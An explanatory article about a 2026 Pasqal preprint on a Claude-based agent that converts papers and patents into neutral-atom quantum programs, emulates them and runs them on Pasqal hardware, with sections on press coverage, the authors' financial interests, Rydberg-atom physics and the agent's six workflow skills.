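# The Pasqal AI agent that writes and runs code on quantum computers

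## What did the August 2026 reports describe?

The Pasqal AI agent reads a scientific paper or patent, writes a control program for a quantum computer, tests the program in simulation and then runs it on the real machine. Three researchers at Pasqal, a French company that builds quantum computers, developed it with Christophe Jurczak, managing partner of the investment firm Quantonation. The preprint *Lowering the implementation barrier of neutral-atom quantum computing with agentic workflows* (Dalyac, Dauphin and colleagues, 28 July 2026) describes three tasks given to the agent: repeating a well-known physics experiment from 2019, looking for magnetic patterns described in a theory paper, and colouring graphs (networks of points and links) by a method from one of Pasqal's patents. The programs ran on two Pasqal machines, one in Canada and one in Saudi Arabia. A second, simpler agent sorted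 633 theory papers by whether current machines could run their proposals.

The work reached the general press in about four weeks. Jurczak described it on his firm's website on 29 July, in Quantonation's *Agentic AI and the New Pace of Quantum Application Development* (2026). Nature published a news report in August, which other outlets retold. On 24 August the Chinese financial news service Cailian (财联社, 2026) published an item headed "AI agent can autonomously generate and run quantum computing code". Zhang Jiaxin (张佳欣, 2026) wrote an article under the same headline for Science and Technology Daily, *AI智能体能自主生成并运行量子计算代码*. On the same day Krzysztof Sulikowski covered the agent for Polish readers in Geekweek Interia's *Rewolucja w kodowaniu. Agent AI programuje komputery kwantowe*. Zhang and Sulikowski both used the term "vibe coding", and in October the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan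 (新智元) still summed up Nature's report that way in *全球17大顶级AI实验室大逃杀* (2026).

Specialists paid the agent less attention, at least at first. Olivier Ezratty's monthly review of quantum news, Opinions Libres' *Actualités quantiques d’août 2026* (2026), covers two Pasqal items, a 256-atom simulation and the company's stock-market listing, but does not mention the agent.

### Language models, agents and vibe coding

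A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict how a text continues. On its own, it can only produce text, which may be working computer code, but it cannot run that code or read the output.

An AI agent is a language model working towards a goal in a loop run by ordinary software called a harness. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools, carries out any action the reply calls for (opening a file, running a program, sending a job to a machine), and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or a person steps in. *Evaluating Verified Autonomy in Quantum Engineering* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines scientific agents as systems that plan actions, use experimental and computational tools, and change course in response to feedback.

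Dalyac and colleagues used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, inside Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming work. They added six "skills", each a package of instructions and code for one stage of the job, and connections to the software that Pasqal already offers its customers. These additions were the new part of what the press described as an AI agent developed by Pasqal. Most of the agent's general ability to read papers and write code came from Claude.

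Vibe coding means describing software in ordinary language and having an AI write the code. People had tried it on quantum computers well before August 2026, with mixed results. The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Computers Aren’t Quite Ready For LLM Vibe Coders, Study Finds* (2025) covered a test in which ChatGPT's programs ran well on IBM's simulator but consistently failed on IBM's hardware. The researchers blamed outdated syntax and the lack of any way to debug. A harness does much to fix the debugging problem, because the agent gets the error message back and can try again. A self-published project site, *Quantum VibeCoding*, reports that one person with no experience of quantum programming used Claude Code to produce more than 100 experiments in 48 hours.

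The label fits the Pasqal agent in the literal sense, because Dalyac and colleagues instructed it in English, though they prefer the term "agentic workflow". But the English is a physicist's, and someone who could not have written the code might well have been unable to write the first prompt either. The agent was to reproduce a particular density-wave phase from a named paper on a named machine, check the result in emulation, and justify any deviation that "preserves the essential physics".

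### Qubits, shots and bitstrings

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can also be in a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1. Engineers can build qubits from single atoms, superconducting circuits or particles of light (Anthropic, *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude*, 2026). The quantum processing unit, or QPU, is the part of the computer that holds and controls the qubits. In Pasqal's machines, each qubit is a single uncharged atom that lasers hold and control.

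Superposition matters more as the number of qubits grows. For $N$ qubits there are $2^N$ possible rows of zeros and ones, and the state of the QPU assigns a number, called an amplitude, to every one of them:

$$|\psi\rangle = \sum_{s} c_s\,|s\rangle$$

Here $s$ runs over all the rows and $c_s$ is the amplitude of row $s$. In one of the Pasqal experiments the QPU held 56 atoms, which gives about 72 quadrillion amplitudes. An ordinary computer cannot store that many, although for some states approximate methods avoid the need to.

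The user cannot measure the amplitudes directly. Measuring a qubit gives either 0 or 1, so one run of the program, called a shot, yields one string of 56 digits, called a bitstring. The bitstring $s$ appears with probability $|c_s|^2$. To learn about the state, the user has to run the same program many times and look at the statistics. In the preprint, the number of shots ranges from 200 per step in the graph-colouring test to 2,000 for the 56-atom experiment.

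That is a tiny sample of 72 quadrillion possibilities, so physicists don't use it to reconstruct the whole state. They calculate a few summary quantities, called observables, such as how often a given atom reads 1 or how often two atoms a certain distance apart both read 1. A few hundred shots are enough for these. If an atom reads 1 about half the time, 300 shots measure that frequency to within roughly 3 percentage points and 2,000 shots to within about 1. The user chooses the observables, and the graph can look clean even if the choice was poor.

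Today's quantum computers are error-prone because their qubits are very sensitive to disturbance. They have hundreds to thousands of qubits, which Anthropic says is too few for many of the algorithms that promise an advantage over ordinary computers. They are fairly well suited to quantum simulation, which means steering one quantum system so that it behaves like another. Zhang gives a catalyst and a material with unusual magnetism as examples of what a user might simulate. In Pasqal's machines, atoms stand in for the tiny magnets inside a material. The user places the atoms so that they influence one another as the theory prescribes, lets them evolve, and measures them instead of the material.

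The word "simulation" is ambiguous here because it also covers the reverse case, in which an ordinary computer predicts what the QPU will do. A program that does this is called an emulator. The Pasqal agent tests its work on emulators before sending anything to the QPU, and two of its three jobs on the QPU were quantum simulations.

Pasqal customers use software to submit jobs to a queue over the internet and get bitstrings back, so a language model with the right tools can do everything a remote human user can.

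### "By itself"

The headlines emphasized the agent's independence. The Chinese headline includes the word for "autonomously". Geekweek Interia's sharing title translates as "Artificial intelligence itself writes and runs code on a quantum computer", with a teaser about whether people would now be pushed aside. Both journalists qualify this in their articles. Zhang writes that in one test the agent needed a good deal of guidance before its program made physical sense, and that people remain indispensable where physical accuracy matters. Sulikowski mentions in his opening paragraph that physicists have to correct the AI's mistakes.

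In their preprint, Dalyac and colleagues describe a workflow that automates the engineering and keeps the researcher "in the loop" for validation. They call human intervention crucial to the scientific validity of the results, since the agent picked an inadequate observable in one test and attributed a labelling bug to the hardware in another. The amount of help varied widely, with three messages from the researchers in one test and 43 exchanges in another.

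The headlines were partly right. Once the researchers had decided what to do, the agent ran campaigns lasting several hours on its own and recovered from a paused QPU and failed jobs without help. It is fair to say that the agent wrote and ran the code "by itself", but not that it established by itself that the code measured the right thing.

Zhang also mistakenly writes that each of the three tests began from a paper describing a physical phenomenon, and that the agent had to find out whether a quantum computer could simulate it. That is true of two tests, but the third began from a patent application and concerned an optimisation problem, estimating how few colours a graph needs if no two linked points may share one. Zhang was retelling Nature's report, so either article could have introduced the mistake. Because of it, readers miss one of the preprint's more interesting claims, that patents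 are a second and largely untapped source of procedures for such agents to try.

Sulikowski's account goes beyond the evidence in a different way. He writes that the method lets single researchers do what used to take whole teams of experts, and quotes Jurczak: "I can do it alone, from my own couch in Dallas, Texas". Jurczak also writes in his Quantonation post that he took part from his couch, without having built either machine. But he worked with three co-authors from the company that built them, so the preprint doesn't test what one outsider can do alone.

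His own earlier project comes closer to one. He turned dozens of literary texts into graphs and the graphs into arrangements of atoms. He started every job from a chat window with Claude, including 114 hours of work on a real Pasqal processor. This is his own account, and he runs an investment firm that specialises in quantum technology, but it suggests that the remote part of the claim is sound.

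Zhang also reports on Nouhaila Innan, a physicist at New York University Abu Dhabi, whose team adapted an open LLaMA-family model to write quantum code. Their tool cannot yet run the code on its own, but it has cut some four-day jobs to one day. The Pasqal agent stood out in the press coverage because it could run code as well as write it, though other groups had also built agents that did both. In September, Guo and colleagues cited the preprint as one of several recent efforts to apply agents to quantum experiments and software.

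### The authors and their interests

Constantin Dalyac, Alexandre Dauphin and Loïc Henriet all work for Pasqal, and Zhang identifies Henriet as its chief technology officer. The preprint cites work by all three. Dalyac and Henriet co-wrote the 2022 paper on Pulser, the programming library in which the agent writes its control programs. Dauphin co-wrote a paper that the preprint cites for Pasqal's cloud software. Henriet is one of two people named on the patent application that the agent had to implement.

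Employees tested their employer's product, partly on an invention by one of them. The people who caught the agent's errors also knew the machines, the software and the source material about as well as anyone could. A user without that background would presumably have caught fewer errors, but the preprint has no figures for such users.

Jurczak has a financial interest in the work. Geekweek Interia calls him a co-founder of Pasqal, and his Quantonation post discusses the joint work under the heading of a "Quantonation ecosystem", alongside the companies Kipu Quantum and Quantum Signals. The post ends with the consequences for investors. He expects agents to widen the market for quantum computing from a few hundred specialist teams to many more scientists, engineers and analysts. He thinks access will matter more than the number of qubits, and he expects value to move towards whatever makes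 the hardware easy to reach. He may be right, but this view suits his interests, because he backs machines that customers can already rent online.

Pasqal was also going public. On 26 May, two months before the preprint, Pasqal (2026) announced the public filing for a merger with Bleichroeder Acquisition Corp. II, a special purpose acquisition company, which is a listed shell that takes a private business public by merging with it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission declared the registration effective on 5 August, as Pasqal (2026) reported the next day. The law firm Reed Smith (2026), which advised Bleichroeder, put the cash available at closing at about $360 million. Trading on Nasdaq began on 28 August, four days after the Chinese and Polish articles. The shares rose by as much as 73% that day, then fell back to a gain of about 40%, according to Marchandon's Reuters report, *Pasqal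 shares leap as French quantum firm makes Nasdaq debut*.

None of these documents links the preprint to the listing, and a piece written purely to impress investors would probably not have dwelt on two failures that outsiders could not have discovered. Anyone can also check the first experiment by comparing its curve with the one from 2019. The authors' interests matter more for claims that can't be checked this way. The clearest example is the literature survey's main result, that 49% of the classified papers are compatible with Pasqal's publicly available machines. This is also a claim about the market for those machines.

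## How is a neutral-atom quantum computer programmed?

A user programs Pasqal's machines by choosing where the atoms sit and how a laser's strength and frequency change over a few microseconds. The atom positions are called the register, and the laser settings are called the pulse sequence. Together they make up the whole program, which contains no separate instructions for individual qubits. A published proposal can run on a machine only if its register and pulse sequence fit within the hardware's limits.

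### Trapping and arranging the atoms

Pasqal's qubits are rubidium atoms in a vacuum chamber. *Quantum computing with neutral atoms*, a review by Henriet, Beguin, Jurczak and colleagues (2020), describes how the machine prepares them. Lasers first cool a cloud of about a million atoms. Another beam, split into many spots about 1 µm wide, then picks single atoms out of the cloud. Each spot, called an optical tweezer, holds an atom in place, and the spots can form almost any pattern.

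A tweezer catches an atom only about half the time, because if a second atom enters, the laser light makes the two collide and the tweezer loses both (Browaeys and Lahaye, 2020, *Many-Body Physics with Individually-Controlled Rydberg Atoms*). With 100 tweezers, the chance that all of them fill at once is 1 in $2^{100}$. The machine therefore starts with about twice as many tweezers as the user wants atoms, photographs them, and uses a movable tweezer to carry atoms one by one into the empty places. Each move takes less than a millisecond. A register on Pasqal's machines can therefore use at most about half of the tweezers.

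After the laser pulses, the machine takes another photograph, using the method described in *Probing many-body dynamics on a 51-atom quantum simulator* (2017). The tweezers recapture atoms in the ground state, their lowest-energy state, and these atoms glow in the image. Excited atoms escape and leave dark spots. A glowing atom counts as 0 and a dark spot as 1, so an atom that escapes by accident also counts as 1.

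The machine has to rebuild the register for every shot. In 2020 a full cycle took about 200 milliseconds, of which the computation took less than a tenth of a millisecond. Pasqal's *Technical Overview for Advanced Users Orion Beta* (2025), a data sheet for the generation of machines that includes FC1, gives a minimum rate of one successful shot every four seconds. At that rate, the 2,000 shots of the 56-atom experiment would take a little over two hours.

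### Why excited atoms repel each other

Atoms in the ground state barely affect each other at a distance of several micrometres. The laser makes them interact by lifting each atom's outermost electron to a very high energy level, far from the nucleus, which puts the atom in a Rydberg state. Pasqal's machines use the level with principal quantum number $n = 60$.

A Rydberg atom responds strongly to electric fields because its electron is so far out. Browaeys and Lahaye derive the force between two of them from the energy of two electric dipoles (pairs of separated positive and negative charge). For dipoles of strength $d$ at a distance $r$, this energy is proportional to $d^2/r^3$. An atom in a single Rydberg state has no dipole on average, however, so the direct effect cancels out. What remains is a second-order effect. The dipole energy $V$ slightly mixes the pair's state with other states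 that differ from it in energy by an amount $\Delta$, and this shifts the pair's energy by

$$\frac{V^2}{\Delta} \;\propto\; \frac{d^4}{\Delta\, r^6} \;=\; \frac{C_6}{r^6}$$

The sixth power comes from squaring $1/r^3$. All dependence on the choice of Rydberg level is in the coefficient $C_6$, which grows roughly as $n^{11}$. Doubling the distance between two excited atoms makes the interaction 64 times weaker.

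"Repel" is slightly misleading, because the atoms hardly move during the few microseconds of a program. Their interaction matters because it raises the energy needed to excite both.

### Analog mode and logic gates

Quantum algorithms usually consist of logic gates, which are standard operations on one or two qubits at a time. The CNOT gate, for example, flips one qubit if another is 1. Neutral-atom computers can run such digital programs by storing each qubit in two long-lived ground levels of an atom and aiming lasers at chosen atoms. The lasers excite atoms to the Rydberg state only briefly, to let two atoms interact.

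Gates can express any quantum algorithm and work on different types of machine, but their errors accumulate. Henriet and colleagues reported a two-qubit gate fidelity of 94.1% in 2020. Pritchard (2026) reports in *Neutral atom quantum computing for materials science and quantum chemistry* that several groups have reached about 99.5% or better. At 99.5%, a run of 100 such gates would finish without an error only about 61% of the time.

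The Pasqal machines open to the public work in analog mode instead. One laser illuminates all the atoms, and their joint state evolves continuously under the laser and their mutual repulsion. This needs much less control than a long series of gates, and Henriet and colleagues considered it the most competitive approach to quantum simulation at the time. Analog mode is less general, however, because the problem has to resemble something the atoms do naturally. A program written as a gate circuit won't run on FC1.

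### The three terms of the Hamiltonian

A Hamiltonian is the expression for a quantum system's energy. It also determines how the system changes, because the Schrödinger equation turns a Hamiltonian and a starting state into the state at every later time. For atoms under a single laser it has three terms:

$$\frac{H(t)}{\hbar} = \frac{\Omega(t)}{2}\sum_i \sigma_i^x \;-\; \delta(t)\sum_i n_i \;+\; \sum_{i<j}\frac{C_6}{\hbar\, r_{ij}^6}\, n_i n_j$$

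The indices $i$ and $j$ label the atoms, $r_{ij}$ is the distance between atoms $i$ and $j$, and $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant, which converts frequencies into energies. $n_i$ is 1 if atom $i$ is in the Rydberg state and 0 if it is in the ground state. Pasqal's *Conventions* also includes the laser's phase, which is zero here.

The first term is the drive. The operator $\sigma_i^x$ swaps an atom's ground and Rydberg states, and the Rabi frequency $\Omega$ sets how fast this happens. If the laser's frequency matches the transition between the two states, a lone atom that starts in the ground state is in the Rydberg state after time $t$ with probability $\sin^2(\Omega t/2)$. At $\Omega/2\pi = 2$ MHz, it is fully excited after 0.25 µs and back in the ground state after 0.5 µs. Switching the laser off between those times leaves the atom in a superposition of the two states.

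The detuning $\delta$, in the second term, is the gap between the laser's frequency and the atom's. Every excited atom contributes $-\delta$ to the energy, so a positive detuning favours excitation and a negative one discourages it.

The third term adds the repulsion $C_6/r_{ij}^6$ for every pair in which both atoms are excited. Pulser's *Programming a neutral-atom QPU* points out that the user can't switch this repulsion off or adjust it during a run. The user can only set it in advance, by choosing how far apart to place the atoms.

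Physicists had studied this Hamiltonian, the quantum Ising model, for decades as a model of magnetism. The ground and Rydberg states represent a tiny magnet pointing down or up, and $\Omega$ and $\delta$ act as magnetic fields in two directions.

### The blockade radius

A laser tuned to the atoms' own frequency can excite either of two nearby atoms in the ground state. Exciting both takes an extra energy of $C_6/r^6$. If that is much more than $\hbar\Omega$, the laser no longer matches the energy required and can't excite both, an effect called the Rydberg blockade. The pair instead goes into an equal superposition of "only the first is excited" and "only the second is excited", which is an entangled state.

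The blockade radius $R_b$ is the distance at which the interaction equals the drive:

$$\frac{C_6}{R_b^6} = \hbar\Omega \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R_b = \left(\frac{C_6}{\hbar\Omega}\right)^{1/6} \propto\; \Omega^{-1/6}$$

Weakening the drive increases the radius only slightly. Halving $\Omega$ adds 12% to $R_b$. Doubling $R_b$ requires a drive 64 times weaker, which would lengthen one cycle of excitation from 0.5 µs to 32 µs for a drive that started at 2 MHz.

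The figures in the preprint imply a blockade radius of about 6.4 µm on FC1, since Dalyac and colleagues give $R_b/a = 1.28$ for atoms at a spacing $a$ of 5 µm and a full drive of 2 MHz. Pasqal's documentation offers a way to check this. Pasqal's *Devices and Virtual Devices* lists $C_6/\hbar$ as 865,723 for level 60, with frequencies in radians per microsecond and distances in micrometres. In those units a drive of 2 MHz is $2\pi \times 2 \approx 12.57$, so

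$$R_b = \left(\frac{865{,}723}{12.57}\right)^{1/6} \approx 6.40\ \text{µm}$$

The numbers agree. They also agree for the preprint's second experiment, where a spacing of 5.3 µm goes with a ratio of 1.21.

When two atoms are 5 µm apart, their interaction is 4.4 times as strong as the drive. For a constant laser at the atoms' own frequency, the calculated chance of finding both excited stays below 4%. At 10 µm, the interaction is only 0.07 times as strong as the drive, and the same laser can excite both atoms almost every time. Pasqal's *Register and Rydberg-Atom Interactions* recommends the blockade radius as a useful approximation for problems in which two atoms either interact or don't. The approximation is less exact over a long program because, even at 10 µm, the remaining interaction shifts the phase of the doubly excited state by about 5 radians in 6 µs, most of a full turn.

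A typical program uses all three terms. Pritchard describes one for a row of atoms in which only direct neighbours block each other. The laser comes on with a strongly negative detuning, so the lowest-energy arrangement has every atom in the ground state. The detuning then rises to a positive value, slowly enough that the atoms stay in the lowest-energy arrangement as that arrangement changes, and every second atom ends up excited. The final detuning has to lie between zero and the interaction of two neighbours, which is about 8.8 MHz at a spacing of 5 µm. Below that range the atoms stay in the ground state, and far above it they all become excited despite the repulsion.

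### What FC1 and SA1 allow

Dalyac and colleagues give these limits for FC1. The right-hand column follows from the formulas above.

| Setting | Limit on FC1 | Effect on a program |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing of atoms | at least 5 µm | neighbours interact at 8.8 MHz at most |
| Drive, $\Omega/2\pi$ | at most 2 MHz | exciting a lone atom takes at least 0.25 µs |
| Detuning, $\lvert\delta\rvert/2\pi$ | at most 10 MHz | at full drive, $\delta$ can be at most five times $\Omega$ |
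| Length of sequence | at most 6 µs | room for 12 full cycles at full drive |
| Laser | the same for all atoms | no separate control of single atoms |

FC1 has up to 100 qubits and stands in Sherbrooke, Québec. It was the second machine Pasqal opened to the public on its cloud service. SA1 belongs to a newer generation. Pasqal's *QPUs* lists it with 140 to 200 qubits, the same minimum spacing and maximum sequence length as FC1, and more room to spread the atoms out. SA1 is in Saudi Arabia, presumably at the oil company Aramco's data centre in Dhahran. Pasqal and Aramco activated the kingdom's first quantum computer there, a 200-qubit Pasqal machine, according to Arab News' *Aramco launches Saudi Arabia’s first quantum computer* (2026).

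These limits change with upgrades. The 2025 data sheet gives the same limits on spacing, drive and duration as the preprint, but a different maximum detuning, 7.75 MHz. Pasqal's list of machines still gives a maximum radius of 35 µm for FC1's generation, although the 100-atom array in the preprint's second experiment reaches about 41 µm from its centre. Pasqal tells users to fetch the current values from the machine's live configuration. Anyone who plans an experiment from a published table may rule out something the machine can do.

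### From a published idea to a run

Dalyac and colleagues use the term "implementation barrier" for everything between a published procedure and a result from the QPU. They say a person needs a command of quantum physics, software engineering, numerical simulation, cloud computing and the hardware. Many researchers know one or two of these fields well.

Theory papers often give ratios, such as $\delta/\Omega$ and $R_b/a$, which the user first has to convert into megahertz and micrometres for the machine. Suppose a paper calls for a detuning of eight times the drive. FC1 allows at most 10 MHz of detuning, so the drive can be at most 1.25 MHz. Lowering the drive from 2 MHz to 1.25 MHz increases the blockade radius from 6.4 to 6.9 µm, so the atoms have to be 5.4 µm apart instead of 5 µm to keep $R_b/a$ at 1.28. One cycle of excitation also takes 0.8 µs instead of 0.5 µs, so only 7.5 cycles fit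 into the 6 µs sequence. The user has to judge whether that is enough time for the slow change of detuning that the theory assumes.

The user then writes the code in Pulser by picking a device, placing the atoms, choosing a laser channel and adding the pulses. Pasqal's *Send a job to Fresnel* sets out further steps for real hardware. The atoms have to sit on a layout of traps, preferably one that Pasqal has already calibrated, and the user can test the program on an emulator that applies the QPU's acceptance rules. Testing matters because Pulser can also describe operations that the public machines can't perform, including the gates and local control in Pasqal's *Introduction to Extended Usage*. Pasqal warns in *Pulse-level programming with Pulser* that using the library directly "requires advanced knowledge" of pulses and of how the devices work.

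Some mistakes pass all of these checks. Pulser expects the drive strength in radians per microsecond. If a user enters 2, meaning 2 megahertz, the drive is about six times too weak and the blockade radius is 8.7 µm instead of 6.4 µm. Both the intended and the entered drive strengths are allowed, so the job runs and returns bitstrings. The digits of each bitstring follow the order of the atoms in the register, and an analysis that assumes another order assigns the results to the wrong atoms, again without an error message.

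Simpler libraries, like agents, can make these computers easier to program. Pasqal's *Programming with QoolQit* describes one in which the user works in unit-free quantities and the software converts them for a particular machine. That deals with the megahertz mistake, but the user still has to extract the procedure from the paper and decide what to measure.

Dalyac and colleagues write that the barrier often takes more effort than developing the original scientific idea, and that it leaves many workable proposals untried. The documentation makes it plausible that the job needs a specialist. But the preprint has no timings of people doing the same work without an agent, so the comparison of effort rests on the authors' own experience.

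## How does the agent get from a document to a run on the machine?

The agent uses six skills to get from a document to analysed results, and all of them work from one structured file that describes the planned experiment. Inside Claude Code, the model (Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5) reads a skill's instructions when a task needs them.

Dalyac and colleagues describe skills and tools, not a model specially trained for quantum computing.

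| Skill | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `paper_to_spec` | a paper, patent, technical report or plain description | a specification of the experiment |
| `spec_to_sequence` | the specification | a program in Pulser |
| `validate_emu` | the program | a quick prediction, without and with noise |
| `noise_emulate` | the program and the QPU's current noise data | a detailed prediction and a band of acceptable results |
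| `qpu_submit` | the program | calibration values, if wanted, and jobs in the queue |
| `harvest_and_analyze` | the bitstrings of finished jobs | observables, compared with the predictions |

### What Pasqal's software already supplied

Much of this pipeline existed before the agent. *Pulser* (Silvério, Grijalva and colleagues, 2021) presented an open-source library that included simulation routines for small systems. A newer package, emu-mps, emulates larger ones. The Pasqal Cloud SDK (software development kit) lets a program send jobs to the QPUs and fetch their calibration data and noise models.

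Pasqal's *Batches of jobs* explains that an SDK user can keep a batch "open", which reserves the QPU while the user reads one result and works out the next job. A "mappable register" lets each job in a batch fill a different selection of the same traps. Pasqal's customers can already use one command to resubmit every job that ended in an error, so the agent's recovery from failed jobs is less remarkable than it sounds.

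The agent added the ability to choose among these functions and connect them for a particular experiment. Normally a person does that after reading the documentation.

### The specification file

`paper_to_spec` writes the experiment's physical parameters, observables and constraints to `experiment_spec.json`, a plain-text file of names and values that both people and programs can read. Dalyac and colleagues don't print an example, but their settings for the second test suggest that one would specify 49 atoms spaced 5.3 µm apart on a triangular lattice, a drive of 2 MHz, a detuning that rises from −4 MHz over 4 µs, 300 shots per data point, and the quantity to calculate from the bitstrings.

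The researcher can read, change or approve this file before anything runs. Checking the file is easier than reviewing code, because a physicist who has never used Pulser can still spot a wrong spacing or detuning.

`spec_to_sequence` then produces the Pulser program, with a standard function, `build_sequence`, that the emulation, calibration and hardware stages all call. A change to the specification therefore reaches all three stages. For example, if the researcher reduces the spacing from 5.3 to 5 µm, the emulator and the QPU both get the new positions, and $R_b/a$ rises from 1.21 to 1.28 in both. Without a shared source, someone could correct the program for the QPU, forget to update the emulation, and compare the data with a prediction for a different experiment.

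But mistakes spread in the same way. If `paper_to_spec` misreads the paper, the later stages will be consistent with each other but based on the wrong experiment. The agent made this type of error in the second test, when it kept only two of the theory paper's four observables and dropped the one that identifies the pattern. Listing the observables in the specification makes such an omission visible, but only to someone who knows which ones should be there.

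`spec_to_sequence` can also mistranslate a correct specification, for instance by mixing up megahertz and radians per microsecond. The emulator may not expose the error because it runs the same faulty program, so someone has to compare the emulated result with the paper's prediction.

### Emulation without and with noise

Dalyac and colleagues write that every protocol is emulated before it reaches the QPU. The `validate_emu` skill does a first screening in the cloud. It starts with a noiseless run, which predicts what a perfect machine would measure. If the expected pattern is missing from this run, the program is probably wrong, or the theory doesn't apply to this setup. The skill then repeats the emulation with the noise parameters of the actual QPU. If the pattern appears in the first run but not the second, the program isn't worth QPU time. In the first test, the researchers told the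 agent to propose a submission plan only if this stage ended in "GO".

Pasqal's *Noise Model and Noisy Simulations* lists many sources of noise, including variations in the laser's strength, decay of the Rydberg state, errors in reading the atoms, and the atoms' thermal motion, which changes the laser frequency they experience. In Pasqal's example, a temperature of 11 µK typically shifts the detuning by around 0.28 radians per microsecond from shot to shot. That is only about 0.045 MHz, on a machine whose detuning goes up to 10 MHz, but over a 6 µs program it moves the phase of a superposition by about 1.7 radians, roughly a quarter of a turn.

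A user working by hand can easily leave all this out. Pulser's emulators include no noise by default, so the user has to ask for the QPU's own noise model. Pasqal's *Emulators* describes another easily missed setting, `mimic_qpu`, without which the cloud service checks emulator jobs less strictly than QPU jobs. A skill can apply the right settings every time, although the preprint doesn't say whether `validate_emu` uses `mimic_qpu`.

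`noise_emulate` makes a more detailed prediction using one noiseless run and forty noisy ones on a local GPU, a processor suited to large parallel calculations. Describing $N$ noisy qubits exactly requires $4^N$ numbers, compared with $2^N$ for a noiseless state. To avoid storing $4^N$ numbers, emu-mps follows one possible history, called a trajectory, at a time, as Pasqal's documentation describes. In each trajectory, the state evolves and undergoes sudden random changes, called quantum jumps, at certain moments. The average over many trajectories approximates the noisy state.

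The spread of the forty trajectories gives a band of plausible values for each observable. The skill widens this band to allow for remaining calibration errors in the Rabi frequency and the detuning. `harvest_and_analyze` later checks the QPU's data against the widened band. The skill fetches the noise data live from the device, so the band reflects the machine's current condition rather than data sheet values.

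Forty trajectories are enough for a rough band. Dalyac and colleagues describe it in their appendix as a quantile envelope, which leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest values. A band meant to hold 95% of the trajectories would exclude one of the forty at each end, so each edge would depend on only one or two runs. For the second test, they plot two standard deviations on either side instead. With forty runs, the standard deviation is uncertain by about 11%.

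The band may also be too wide to be a strict test. It seems to show the spread of single trajectories, while each QPU data point in the second test is an average over 300 shots. If the noise varies independently from shot to shot, averaging reduces its scatter by a factor of about 17. A measured average could then differ from the predicted average by many times its statistical error and still fall inside the band. Part of the width is justified, since a calibration error affects every shot in the same direction and doesn't average out, but comparing the two averages directly would be a stricter test.

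### Why large registers are hard to emulate

The most direct emulation method stores every amplitude. *Efficient Emulation of Neutral Atom Quantum Hardware* (Bidzhiev, Grava and colleagues, 2025) presents emu-sv, which uses this method, alongside emu-mps. At 16 bytes per amplitude, 26 qubits take about 1 gigabyte. The calculation needs many vectors of that size at once, so a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory can handle only about 27 qubits. For 49 atoms, a single copy of the state would take 9 petabytes, or 9 million gigabytes.

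emu-mps gets further by storing the state as a matrix-product state. It treats the atoms as a row and keeps two matrices for each atom, one for a reading of 0 and one for a reading of 1. To find the amplitude of a bitstring, it picks the matching matrix for each atom and multiplies them in order:

$$c_{s_1 s_2 \ldots s_N} = A_1^{s_1} A_2^{s_2} \cdots A_N^{s_N}$$

The first matrix is a single row and the last is a single column, so the product is one number. The maximum width of the matrices is the bond dimension, $\chi$.

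The matrix width needed, $\chi$, depends on entanglement. If the atoms are all independent, as they are at the start of a program, $\chi$ is 1 and each atom needs two numbers, according to Pasqal's *Matrix Product States (MPS)*, so 49 atoms need 98. When atoms are entangled, the matrices must also represent the connections between the left and right parts of the row. In the worst case, $\chi$ doubles with every atom towards the middle, reaching about 17 million for 49 atoms. The emulator therefore sets a maximum for $\chi$ and discards the smallest contributions. This works well for states with little entanglement, which Bidzhiev and colleagues say their users typically encounter.

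Memory and computing time limit how far $\chi$ can be raised to reduce the error. Doubling $\chi$ takes four times the memory and up to eight times the computing time, according to the formulas in Pasqal's *Estimating Memory Consumption and Runtime*. One example there, with 49 atoms and a $\chi$ of 1,600, ran on two GPUs. The formula puts its peak memory at up to about 47 gigabytes, too much for one 40-gigabyte GPU. In the worst case that fits on one GPU, each time step takes roughly 250 seconds. A 4 µs program in steps of 10 nanoseconds would then take 28 hours, and forty trajectories run one after another would take 46 days. Real runs should be much faster, because entanglement takes time to build up and several GPUs can share the trajectories.

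Two-dimensional registers are harder to simulate than chains. If a user numbers a 7 × 7 lattice row by row, an atom and its neighbour in the next row are about seven places apart, and every matrix in between has to encode the correlation between them. Pasqal promises good performance for about 100 atoms in one dimension but only about 40 in two. Noise can make the problem worse. In a Pasqal benchmark with one type of noise, single trajectories needed larger bond dimensions than the noiseless run, even though the average over many trajectories showed weaker correlations.

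This limits the check in the second test, which used triangular arrays of 49 and 100 atoms. Dalyac and colleagues show a noise band for the 49 atoms but none for the 100. They also don't give the bond dimension, so a reader can't judge how accurate the 49-atom band is. Bidzhiev and colleagues warn that the emulator's error is no longer controlled once $\chi$ reaches the maximum. More generally, the emulator is least useful for large, highly entangled states, which are the main reason for using a QPU.

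### Submission and analysis

`qpu_submit` can first run a short calibration to measure how the QPU is currently responding. It passes the results to the experiment's parameters and the noise models, then submits the jobs. Most failures at this stage are obvious, such as a paused QPU or a rejected job, and the agent can react to them.

The cloud service rejects a job if the atoms fill too small a share of the traps. This minimum wasn't among the limits the agent could retrieve through the software. The agent learned of it from the documentation while working on the third test with the researchers.

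Dalyac and colleagues intend the researcher to use the two emulations to decide whether to submit. They don't describe anything in the software that would stop the agent from submitting without approval.

`harvest_and_analyze` downloads the bitstrings, applies corrections that the device reports, calculates the observables, and compares them with the noiseless prediction and the noise band. Data inside the band suggest that the QPU ran this program about as well as the noise model predicts, but they don't confirm that the observable supports the physical claim. If the data fall outside the band, something is wrong, and the cause could be the hardware, the noise model, the program or the analysis. The agent then has to find an explanation, and in the third test it chose the wrong one for a labelling bug.

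After seeing the results, the researcher can change the register, the pulses or the observable, and the agent repeats the affected stages. Dalyac and colleagues write that the workflow retains such input for future experiments, though they don't explain how.

### What agents need from a quantum computer

Jurczak, an investor in Pasqal, argues in his Quantonation post that a capable language model isn't enough, and sets three requirements for the hardware. The first is availability, which he says was never a problem on Pasqal's machines outside two days of planned maintenance a month. The second is consistent calibration data and noise models that software can read directly. He calls Pasqal's foundations here exceptional but sees room for improvement, which matters because the noise band can only be as good as the noise model behind it. The third is structured, up-to-date documentation written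 for agents and connected to tools they can run.

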